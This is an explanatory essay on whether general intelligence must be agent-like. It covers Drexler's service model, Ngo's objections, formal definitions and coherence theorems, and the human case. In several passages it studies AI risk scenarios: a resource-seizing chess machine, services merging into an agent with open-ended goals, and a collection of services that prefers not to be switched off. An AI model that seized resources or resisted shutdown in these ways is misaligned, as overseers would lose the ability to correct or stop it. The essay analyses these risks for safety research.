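# Whether general intelligence must be agent-like: the argument from the human case and the argument from tasks that resist division

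## The question and where it came from

General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can. An agent, loosely, is something that pursues goals by acting on the world. Humans have general intelligence and are also agents. Much of the writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that a machine with general intelligence would be an agent too. This assumption matters for safety because many of the catastrophes researchers worry about involve a system that pursues a goal for a long time and against resistance.

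The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the assumption. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general intelligence could be a property of many limited AI systems working together, without any single agent that does everything. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with him for some months and remained sceptical. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) gave two main reasons to expect agents anyway: humans are the only example of general intelligence so far, and many complex tasks do not split into parts.

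Suppose a drug company wants to automate its research, its strategy and the execution of its plans. If Drexler is right, it ends up with many separate systems. One searches the literature, another proposes molecules, and others run simulations or deal with suppliers. For strategy, the directors choose from a menu of plans, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks. Ngo doubts that this arrangement would last. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep a chief executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that decides and acts, and its owners may well give it a goal like "maximise shareholder value".

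Drexler answers that speed pushes people to hand control to machines in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but strategy unfolds slowly. A system that can make excellent decisions can just as well suggest excellent options, so senior people can keep their authority and lose little by doing so. This seems right for a firm with time to think, but it is less convincing for one whose rival has already dropped the approval step and moves faster as a result. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees the merger scenario is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. The two disagree about how likely it is.

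### Drexler's model

The model is called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Here, an AI service delivers a bounded result for a known task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler (2018) gave translation as the prime example in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report of the same title. A translation system takes in a string of characters and returns another. It would translate better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motives, and it could in principle know more about all of these than any person does. Even with that knowledge, it would have nothing left to do after returning the text.

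Any fixed set of such services would leave gaps, which Drexler fills with a service that develops new services. When a client asks for something no existing system does, this service interprets the request, asks for clarification, suggests an implementation, and then builds, tests and deploys it. Other services monitor the result and upgrade it. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. A task that falls into a gap goes to a broader and slower tile, a process that trains a suitable system on demand. If that fails, the task goes to a still broader and more resource-intensive tile, which does AI research. The whole collection can therefore perform, or come to perform, any task, which is why Drexler said in the talk that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

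All of this relies on a distinction between learning and competence. A brilliant engineer who could no longer form new memories would still be a brilliant engineer. Software developers routinely separate the two. A released system can stay fixed while its developers pool the experience of thousands of copies and train the next version elsewhere. A system that builds new capabilities therefore need not modify itself. Humans learn and perform with the same brain, and Drexler thinks this has misled people about machines. He lists features that evolved organisms must have but engineered systems can lack, including continuous existence, self-modification and agency directed at the world.

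Drexler also shows how a broad task, engineering design, could be divided. A conversational layer turns the client's talk and sketches into an informal description, and another layer turns that into a formal specification. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, while a library stores good designs for reuse. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way, and Drexler adds that hiding these steps inside a single opaque agent would not eliminate them. The functions must exist in either kind of system, but whether people can draw clean boundaries around them without losing quality is a separate question, and much of Ngo's reply depends on it.

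Drexler's account still includes agents. He is inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best understood as aiming at goals. By that standard he counts self-driving cars, which pursue bounded goals, as agents, and he wants more of them. In CAIS, such agents are products of the services. A general-purpose agent that rewrites itself would be another product, harder to build and no more useful than the services that already exist. Drexler sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build the unsafe kind unless others actively prevent it. His thesis is that general intelligence can arrive without such an agent, and probably before one.

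### Ngo's reply

Ngo concludes that agent-like AI with open-ended goals is the most likely form for the first strongly superhuman AGI. An open-ended goal, such as "maximise shareholder value", has no fixed end point, deadline or resource limit, whereas "translate this book by Friday on this computer" has all three.

(a) The only known general intelligence is a species of agent-like individuals with open-ended goals.

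(b) Humans were shaped by largely unconstrained interaction with the world, both as a species and as individuals.

(c) Many complex tasks are hard to divide into parts that different workers or programs can do separately, with little communication, and then combine into a good result.

Humans reuse most of the same faculties across most tasks. If many services would need similar faculties, one system with all of them is likely to be more efficient than separate services.

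Ngo calls the human case "a basic prior", a starting expectation that later evidence can shift. He thinks it carries more weight if AI progress comes mainly from semi-random search with a great deal of computing power, as in evolution, and less from principled design. He says many machine learning researchers expect to reach superhuman AI by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in simulated worlds. Using agents trained this way as services would not in itself make them bounded.

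Drexler agrees that human intelligence is the only known example of general intelligence and that it emerged from open-ended interaction with the world. He even calls it plausible that a machine would need human-like learning to acquire a general ability to learn. But he denies that the goals come with the skills. He thinks a system can explore freely, pick up general skills and then apply them to bounded tasks, and he sees no reason why life goals would emerge from learning to do even an unlimited number of such tasks. The two men therefore largely agree on the facts about humans but disagree about what to infer from that single case.

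The premise about decomposition allows for modules, which are parts of a system with their own functions and limited connections to the other parts. Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and what passes across its interfaces, the points where modules exchange information. Developers can instead use end-to-end training, in which they train the whole system on the final result and let it learn its own parts and interfaces. Ngo observed that this already beat other approaches on the fairly simple tasks of 2019. He also rejects counting any useful computation as a service, because then each lobe of the human brain would be a service and the model would no longer exclude anything.

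Drexler replies that end-to-end training makes sense within a single service but makes little sense for all tasks at once. He asks what single objective would train one system to converse, drive a car and do AI research. This is a fair challenge to the training method, but it doesn't refute the premise about shared faculties. A service that drafts contracts and a service that reviews them need much the same knowledge, however their developers train them. Ngo adds that if a system could learn new tasks as quickly as humans do, its owners wouldn't have to retrain it, and he sees little reason to still call such a system a service.

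If complex tasks resist division and different tasks draw on the same faculties, it follows that a general intelligence would be a unified system, but not that it would have goals. It could still be one very broad tool that answers each request and then stops. Ngo gets from unity to goals through a component he calls an overseer, which engineers now often call an orchestrator. It divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. He argues that to do this for arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and probably training episodes of arbitrary length, so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. Much depends on whether the overseer is goal-oriented, because if it is, it can use every other module to pursue its goals. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, in which case the dispute is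 again about how much performance is lost by dividing the work.

Ngo also expects researchers to be biased against approaches that don't involve an individual with goals, even if they work equally well, because humans think in terms of such individuals. This bias could help agents get built first, but it gives no reason to think they are better.

Ngo also summarizes his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it will be to ensure that it is safe on its own, and the less powerful each service is, the harder it will be to combine many of them into something that can compete with a unified agent. This is a good warning to designers but an incomplete argument against CAIS, because there can still be a level of power at which both difficulties are manageable. Ngo's point about safety also depends on treating power as a single quantity. The translation system in Drexler's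 talk has enormous knowledge but almost no scope for action, and it is not obvious that more knowledge of chemistry would make it harder to control.

### Six properties under one word

Drexler and Ngo both rely on the word "agent", but the field has still not settled what it means. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition. They point out that even two leading AI companies stress different things: OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. The survey sorts the field by five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. None of these separates a bounded goal from an open-ended one, or one system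 from a coordinated group, which are the distinctions Drexler and Ngo are arguing about, though the dimensions are sensible for measuring products.

For their dispute it helps to split "agent-like" into six properties.

- Acting on the world: the system's outputs change things outside it without a person carrying them out.
- Goal-directedness: the system chooses actions because of their expected outcomes, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
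- Long horizon: its choices take account of outcomes many steps or a long time ahead.
- Open-ended goal: what it pursues has no fixed end point, deadline or resource limit.
- Persistence: it carries memory and aims over from one task to the next.
- Unity: one system does the work itself, as opposed to a group of systems with separate jobs.

In Ngo's argument, a unified agent is a single AI system that does most cognitive tasks itself and pursues goals across them. Something can have some of these properties without the others, as six familiar examples show.

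| | Acts on the world | Goal-directed | Long horizon | Open-ended goal | Persistent | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | Only its setting | Yes |
| Translation system | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Only on the board | Yes, within chess | To the end of the game | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Chatbot | Mostly through its users | Disputed | Usually one conversation | No | Only with added memory | Usually |
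| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, within the task | Length of the task | Usually not | Partly, through files | Sometimes |
| Firm | Yes | Largely | Years | Often | Yes | No |

A thermostat follows a fixed rule and does not weigh outcomes, although holding a room at 20 degrees with no end date looks like an open-ended goal. It will keep heating the room even if someone opens a window in January. A chess program does weigh outcomes, even in positions that nobody has seen before, and its goal is bounded only because its time and hardware are limited. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine set on playing the best possible game of chess could serve that aim by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A goal as narrow as playing a board game can therefore be open-ended if nothing limits the means.

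A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs, reads the errors and tries again. It has more of the six properties than a chatbot, even when both use the same language model. Developers may build it as one system or as an orchestrator with several helpers, so its entry under unity depends on the product.

Firms are the most awkward case for both sides. Drexler cites them in his own support, saying that superhuman competence already exists in organisations with an extensive division of labour. Firms do show that very broad competence does not require a single mind that does all the work. But a firm can have an open-ended goal even if every job in it is bounded, so limiting each job does not guarantee that the firm's goal is limited. Drexler concedes something close to this when he says that organisations that use AI services would naturally pursue resources and power. The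 example also cannot settle whether agents are dispensable, because a firm is made up of people, who are themselves agents.

### Three claims to keep apart

"General intelligence will be agent-like" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that nothing could have general intelligence without being agent-like. A single counterexample would refute it, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Drexler attacks this claim, which he regards as a long-standing assumption of the field. Ngo does not defend it. He speaks of a prior and of a "most likely candidate", which leaves the alternative possible. The choice of definition can blur this distinction between what is necessary and what is likely. Ngo defines AGI as one unified system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human, which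 excludes a collection of services however much it can do. The definition at the start of this section does not require unity, so that the question stays open.

A weaker claim is that developers who set out to build general intelligence, without trying either to get an agent or to avoid one, will end up with an agent by default. The human case and the supposed bias of researchers bear mainly on this claim. One counterexample would not refute it, because it depends on how people actually build these systems and what their training methods tend to produce.

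The third claim is that agents will displace services where both exist, by doing the work better or more cheaply. The premises about decomposition and shared faculties matter most for this claim, and the fair test is to compare agents and services on the same tasks at the same cost. Ngo holds this claim too. He expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because their internal structure is more efficient and they will optimise harder for self-improvement. He does not trust global coordination to stop people from building them.

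Each claim can also hold for one of the six properties and fail for another. Unity might make a system cheaper while open-ended goals bring no commercial advantage. The claims can also come true at different times. Ngo is sympathetic to the view that AI services will be able to replace humans in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. A system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. He also thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than an agent with unbounded goals. He disagrees with Drexler mostly about what comes after the services and whether the services could compete with it.

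## Whether definitions of intelligence or rationality settle the question

If general intelligence were agent-like by definition, or if a theorem showed that it must be, nobody would need to study humans or run experiments to find out. Three well-known pieces of formal work bear on this question. None of them proves that general intelligence must be agent-like, though some of the work supports weaker claims. The most famous formal definition of machine intelligence describes an agent pursuing goals. A classic theorem about rational choice shows that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximising a number, and a more recent theorem links general competence to an internal model of the world.

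### A measure of intelligence built around agents

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The intelligence of an agent π is

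$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π (the agent) is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
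- V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and not everyone accepts it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge the practical problem that no program can compute K exactly. Neither problem matters much here, because different weights would change the scores but not what kind of thing can be scored.

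Almost any system can count as an agent under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. This player only answers the same question repeatedly. Legg and Hutter also discuss test questions such as asking for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. In an environment made of these, the observation is a question, the action is an answer and the reward is a mark. A machine that answers and then sits idle until the next question can do very well there.

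This framework defines "agent" just as broadly. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside π, which could be a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pressing buttons. Gardner and Baulin (2025) point out in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that some other broad definitions would include thermostats and even soap bubbles. If an agent is anything that turns inputs into outputs, then a general intelligence is an agent, but so is Drexler's translation system, and the claim no longer conflicts with his position.

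The goals come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter say the agent's goal is in one sense fixed, since it is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns reward. They allow that something could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, though nobody could then observe its intelligence. A tester therefore needs goals to measure intelligence. Similarly, a school examiner decides what counts as a good answer, and a pupil with no ambitions can still get the highest mark.

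A better argument for agents is that scoring highly requires planning ahead. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn. Climbing brings none, but sliding down on the next turn brings enough that the two moves together are worth about five times as much as resting. A system that looks only one step ahead never climbs. Legg and Hutter add that for any planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. Their measure also grew out of a ranking topped by AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans for reward across all computable environments. So the measure favours long horizons and behaviour that looks goal-directed. This doesn't show that a system must rank as high as AIXI to perform nearly all human cognitive tasks. Even AIXI gets a new task with each environment, rather than carrying an aim of its own from one to the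 next.

Drexler objects that this approach is too narrow. He argues that studies of superintelligence have typically treated AI as a mind inside a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. A definition in these terms seems to exclude intelligence that belongs to a collection of systems. This criticism applies to the definition's vocabulary but only partly to its formula, because a front desk that passes each request to the right service and returns the result also implements a rule from histories to actions, so the formula can score the whole collection.

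The formula is narrower than Drexler would like because it doesn't separate learning from competence. His brilliant engineer who can't form new memories would do badly in any environment where the player has to discover the rules along the way. The main rival definition, François Chollet's, puts even more weight on learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes it as a measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. Under either definition, Drexler's collection of services would need the service that builds new ones to count as part of the system. Neither definition requires the learner to have open-ended goals.

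### What consistent preferences imply

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences among gambles have a numerical form. Take a program that dispatches parcels, where a parcel can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles over these outcomes, the program ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
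- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.

We can give "today" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. To find the utility of "tomorrow", we offer the program a choice between tomorrow for certain and a gamble that delivers today with probability p and otherwise loses the parcel. By continuity, there is some p at which the program is indifferent. If that p is 0.9, the utility of "tomorrow" is 0.9. By independence, we can then replace "tomorrow" with that gamble wherever it appears inside a more complicated one. Every gamble therefore reduces to some chance of delivery today and some chance of loss. The program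 picks the gamble with the higher chance of delivery today, which is that gamble's expected utility. An express route that delivers today four times in five and otherwise loses the parcel has an expected utility of 0.8, so the program prefers an ordinary route that is certain to deliver tomorrow, which has a utility of 0.9.

Coherence arguments add a reason to satisfy the conditions, which is that violating them loses money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. People in AI safety once commonly argued that a superintelligence would not lose money like this, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

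The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects the last step. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* he writes that no coherence argument shows that a system must have preferences or goals. It might act as it does because somebody programmed it that way, however intelligent it is. Even if a system has preferences, the theorem does not restrict what they are about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. If the utility function assigns 1 to exactly what the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature is a perfect maximiser. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so we cannot predict what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility. Grace notes that Ngo agrees with Shah and that Drexler makes a related argument.

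In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests a more useful test, using the example of two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program takes the rules as input along with the board, so it still plays perfectly, but the lookup program keeps making three in a row and loses. It makes sense to call the searching program goal-directed because we can use its goal to predict what it does in new situations. Coherence alone can't distinguish the two programs, because each one's play fits some utility function.

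Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is one plausible connection. The utility function for the twitching creature has to list every twitch, so it is as long as a full record of the behaviour and predicts nothing new. The goal "win at tic-tac-toe" is very short, yet it predicts the searching program's play under either set of rules. No real machine has the memory to store a separate response to every possible history, so the behaviour of a very capable one probably has a fairly short description. That description might be a goal, but it might equally be a rule such as "translate whatever text arrives".

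The parcel program is a bounded service that satisfies all four conditions. It maximises a utility function that concerns one parcel. Shah describes how two bounded services could handle a longer job. A planner produces a plan within an hour, and an executor spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the one after. Each could be goal-directed within its hour without optimising over the long term.

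The kind of limit matters, though. The parcel program's utility can never exceed 1, but a program that already delivers 99 per cent of parcels on time could still gain a little by taking over the road network. A time limit is more useful because a program can't seize and use much within an hour. But a more capable program can do more in that hour, so a limit that is safe for a weak system may not be safe for a strong one.

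Shah thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He denies only that this is mathematically inevitable, and he wants researchers to look for efficient alternatives.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that a system can be coherent without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. She objects that the debate has concentrated on what is logically possible, when the practical question is which systems are likely to appear. An outside observer can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, but that doesn't make the system coherent with respect to its actual internal preferences.

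Grace imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets less than the original $5 membership offered. This could make sense if the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it values gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values and has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

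Pressure toward coherence can work in three ways. A system may revise its own preferences, its makers may correct it or select better versions, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace expects the revised preferences to resemble the original ones. A buyer who treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start wanting something unrelated. A system that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it also achieves less of it than a coherent system would, so she thinks coherent systems will tend to be more goal-directed.

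This is a reasonable argument about tendencies, but Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the conditions in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years. A system with nothing like preferences may have no internal pressure to meet them, though its makers might still apply pressure from outside. For example, if a shopper won't pay $13 for a red ball but the shopping program buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the shopper has a reason to fix the program.

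Her argument supports the claim about defaults, and it concerns goal-directedness much more than open-endedness. A parcel program that became more coherent would stop wasting money on bad routes, but nothing in that process would give it goals about parcels in general or about next year. Ngo needs a further argument to get from coherent pursuit of a task to a goal with no end point.

### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

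Pressure on each service separately would not make the collection coherent either. Suppose the drug company from the earlier example has three services that rank three plans for a new compound: (A) run a larger trial, (B) license the compound to another firm, or (C) drop it. Between any two plans, the company adopts the one that most of the services rank higher.

| Service | First | Second | Third |
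|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific value | A | B | C |
| Revenue | B | C | A |
| Risk | C | A | B |

Each service ranks the plans consistently. When the plans are compared in pairs, A beats B by two to one because it places higher in the rankings by scientific value and risk. B beats C by two to one in the rankings by scientific value and revenue, and C beats A by two to one in the rankings by revenue and risk. The company as a whole therefore ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. This violates transitivity, so no utility function describes its choices among the three plans. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

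The company can lose money just as the tea drinker did. If it starts with plan C and pays $1,000 for each change that a majority favours, it moves to B, then to A, then back to C, and has spent $3,000 to end up where it started. The order of voting also decides the result, because the plan left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between A and B, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Whoever sets the order, which in a system of services would be the orchestrator, therefore chooses the plan.

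The example shows that a whole need not maximise a utility function even if every part does, but it doesn't show that collections of services must behave this badly. The company could have each service score the plans in dollars, then rank the plans by their total scores, which cannot produce a cycle. The pressure Grace describes would push the owners towards some such repair, as it would in her example of a firm that cycles through three chief executives and wastes effort reversing each one's policies. But the repaired system maximises a sum that its owners chose for this decision, and they can choose a different one for the next.

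Incoherence also does not make a system safe. Suppose we add a fourth plan, D, which is to switch the services off and return the decision to the directors, and all three services rank it last. The votes among A, B and C still run in a circle, but each of those plans beats D by three votes to none. The system therefore consistently prefers to stay on, even though it has no consistent view about the compound.

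### General competence and world models

A theorem from Google DeepMind starts from what a system can do and assumes nothing about whether its preferences are consistent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such internal model, because the world is its own best model.

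The environment must have finitely many states and at least two available actions. Its probabilities must not change over time, it must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the system must see the whole state. The system is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

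The system must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, where n is greater than 1, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot succeeds at a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. If all the conditions hold, anyone who can query the system about different goals can work out an estimate of P that is off by at most

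$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for a depth of 51 and about 0.03 for a depth of 501. A system that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof infers probabilities from the system's choices between goals. Suppose a worn switch works 30 per cent of the time, and the system must choose between getting more than r successes in 100 presses and getting at most r. A perfect system chooses "more than r" when r is small and changes to "at most r" at around r = 30, so the point at which it changes reveals the 30 per cent. An imperfect system's choices reveal the probability less precisely, which is why δ appears in the bound.

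Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's competence condition. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for the theorem's robustness, though the environment was very small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, extends the result to systems that see only part of the state and shows that a choice between two sequences of subgoals is enough.

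The theorem has an exception. A system that only has to achieve its goal with its next action needs no such model, because it can pick the action most likely to work without an estimate of how likely that is. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of such a system, even a perfect one. The argument therefore depends on long horizons, as it did in Legg and Hutter's playground.

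The proof doesn't settle whether general intelligence must be agent-like. It shows that a system able to achieve many goals must have a world model. It doesn't follow that a system with a world model, or with general intelligence, must be an agent.

The system the proof assumes is also very different from Ngo's open-ended agent. It receives its goals as inputs, each goal has a finite number of steps, and the conditions don't require it to have any goals between requests. One of Drexler's services could meet that description if it covered enough goals. So could a collection of services behind a single interface, because the proof holds for any internal design, and the model might then be spread across many modules. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have proved only that the information is present in the system's choices, not that the system uses it to plan.

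They contrast the new result with older theorems about rational choice. Those theorems can assign a utility function and a set of beliefs to a system that acts purely at random, so the assignment doesn't show that the system has learned anything. The new result concerns the environment's true probabilities, so it shows something about what a competent system must have learned, though not about its goals.

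A world model without goals is at least a coherent idea, and Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals that rely on passive oracles, which only answer questions. Experiments would have to show whether training on prediction alone can produce such a model with general intelligence. Even if it can, turning the model into an agent may take little further work. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. A developer would have to add an objective and a method of planning, and the planning could take a lot of computation in a world with many more than 20 states.

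## What the single case of human intelligence can show

Definitions and theorems don't settle whether general intelligence must be agent-like, so the human case matters as evidence. Shah objects that it shows only a correlation between intelligence and agency in a sample of one, which he considers hardly any evidence. But a single observation can sometimes be decisive, as when one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. How much evidence a single case provides depends on what else could have been observed instead.

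### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before anyone considers humans, that agency is necessary for general intelligence. If it is necessary, the first known general intelligence is certain to be an agent. If it isn't, the first one may be an agent anyway, and we can call the probability of that q. Once we observe that humans are agents, the probability that agency is necessary becomes

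$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose the prior probability that general intelligence requires agency, p, is 0.5. Let q be the probability that evolution would have produced an agent even if agency were unnecessary. If q is 0.5, the fact that humans are agents raises the probability that agency is required to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. If q is 0.95, the same fact raises it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or 0.51.

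| Chance of an agent even if agency is unnecessary (q) | Result from a starting probability of 0.5 | Result from a starting probability of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

How much weight the human case deserves depends on the process that produced it. If someone fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only large fish, they have learned very little about whether small fish exist.

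Evolution would probably have filtered out intelligence without agency. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its resting energy. Such an organ helps an animal survive only if it leads to better actions, such as finding more food or avoiding more predators. An animal whose brain could answer questions but not guide its actions would starve. Klotz adds that general intelligence is a response to environments with rapid change, social competition and unpredictable resources, and wastes energy in a stable one. A creature in such a changing environment has to act for itself to survive. So evolution may have been unable to produce general intelligence without agency, even if such intelligence is possible.

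Klotz also warns that a generally intelligent species is a biased judge of what general intelligence is worth. A related bias affects Ngo's argument, because a general intelligence with no goals might never wonder whether goals are necessary. Anyone who asks the question is therefore likely to be an agent already, which raises q further.

Shah grants that the sample gets larger if we count clever animals. Octopuses don't meet the definition of general intelligence, but they seem to be intelligent and goal-directed. Their evolutionary history and nervous system are very different from ours, so they are useful evidence that agency is more than a quirk of vertebrate brains. But natural selection produced octopuses too, so they can't show that agency is more than a quirk of natural selection. If q is 0.95, we would need 14 independent cases to reach the 0.67 probability that one case gives when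 q is 0.5.

A high q weakens the case for necessity, but it can support a prediction about what people will build. Suppose there is a 0.51 chance that agency is necessary, and that AI development, like evolution, has a 95 per cent chance of producing an agent even if agency is unnecessary. The next general intelligence then has a 98 per cent chance of being an agent. If AI development would produce an agent only half the time when agency is unnecessary, the chance falls to 76 per cent, barely above the 75 per cent implied by the even odds we assumed before considering humans. The claim about defaults therefore depends mostly on how closely AI development resembles evolution.

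### Evolution or the history of technology

Shah and Ngo argued about this in 2019. Shah pointed out that Drexler's model is based on how earlier technologies developed, which he considered stronger evidence than how evolution produced general intelligence. People have built looms, calculators and search engines for particular jobs, and none of these has had goals of its own. Ngo replied that past technologies have resembled neither a unified agent with general intelligence nor a distributed system that can do every human task, so he still considered evolution the most relevant comparison. Shah called this "reference class tennis", meaning that each side keeps responding with the comparison that suits it, though he agreed that evolution deserves some weight.

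Ngo is right that the history of technology contains no general intelligence, but it does contain a lot of information about how engineers work and what customers pay for, which evolution can't provide. We can use both comparisons by asking what made humans into agents and then checking whether the same cause operates in AI development.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo chose evolution because AI progress may also depend on semi-random search. Modern training fits this description fairly well, since developers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to reduce a model's errors, but don't design the resulting structure. Shah draws a narrower lesson. He regards evolution as a rather stupid, blind search over a large space, so the human case makes him warier of building AI by evolutionary search, but not much more confident that all good AI systems must be goal-directed.

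*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that AGI is unlikely to come about the way human intelligence did. In the analogy, people write an outer algorithm that runs an automated search, and the search finds an inner algorithm that has general intelligence, much as evolution found the human brain. One consideration in favour of the essay's view is that people invented the familiar learning methods themselves rather than leaving a search to discover them. That is a good reason to doubt that a search must reinvent learning, as evolution did. But it doesn't show what goals a trained model will have, because developers can understand a learning method without knowing what a particular model has learned from it.

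AI development also differs from evolution in ways that make it faster. Training uses information from every unsuccessful attempt, whereas an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing to the next generation. AI researchers can copy ideas from other projects, while bats can't inherit the wings of birds. But whether the result is an agent depends more on what the search rewards than on how fast it is, and even a semi-random search can reward something quite different from survival.

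### Flight before aircraft

Flight shows that natural examples can mislead. In 1780, before balloons had carried anyone, an inventor could observe three groups of animals that had evolved powered flight separately: birds, bats and insects. This was a better sample than one species with general intelligence. All three groups flapped their wings, so the inventor might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that a flying machine must flap too.

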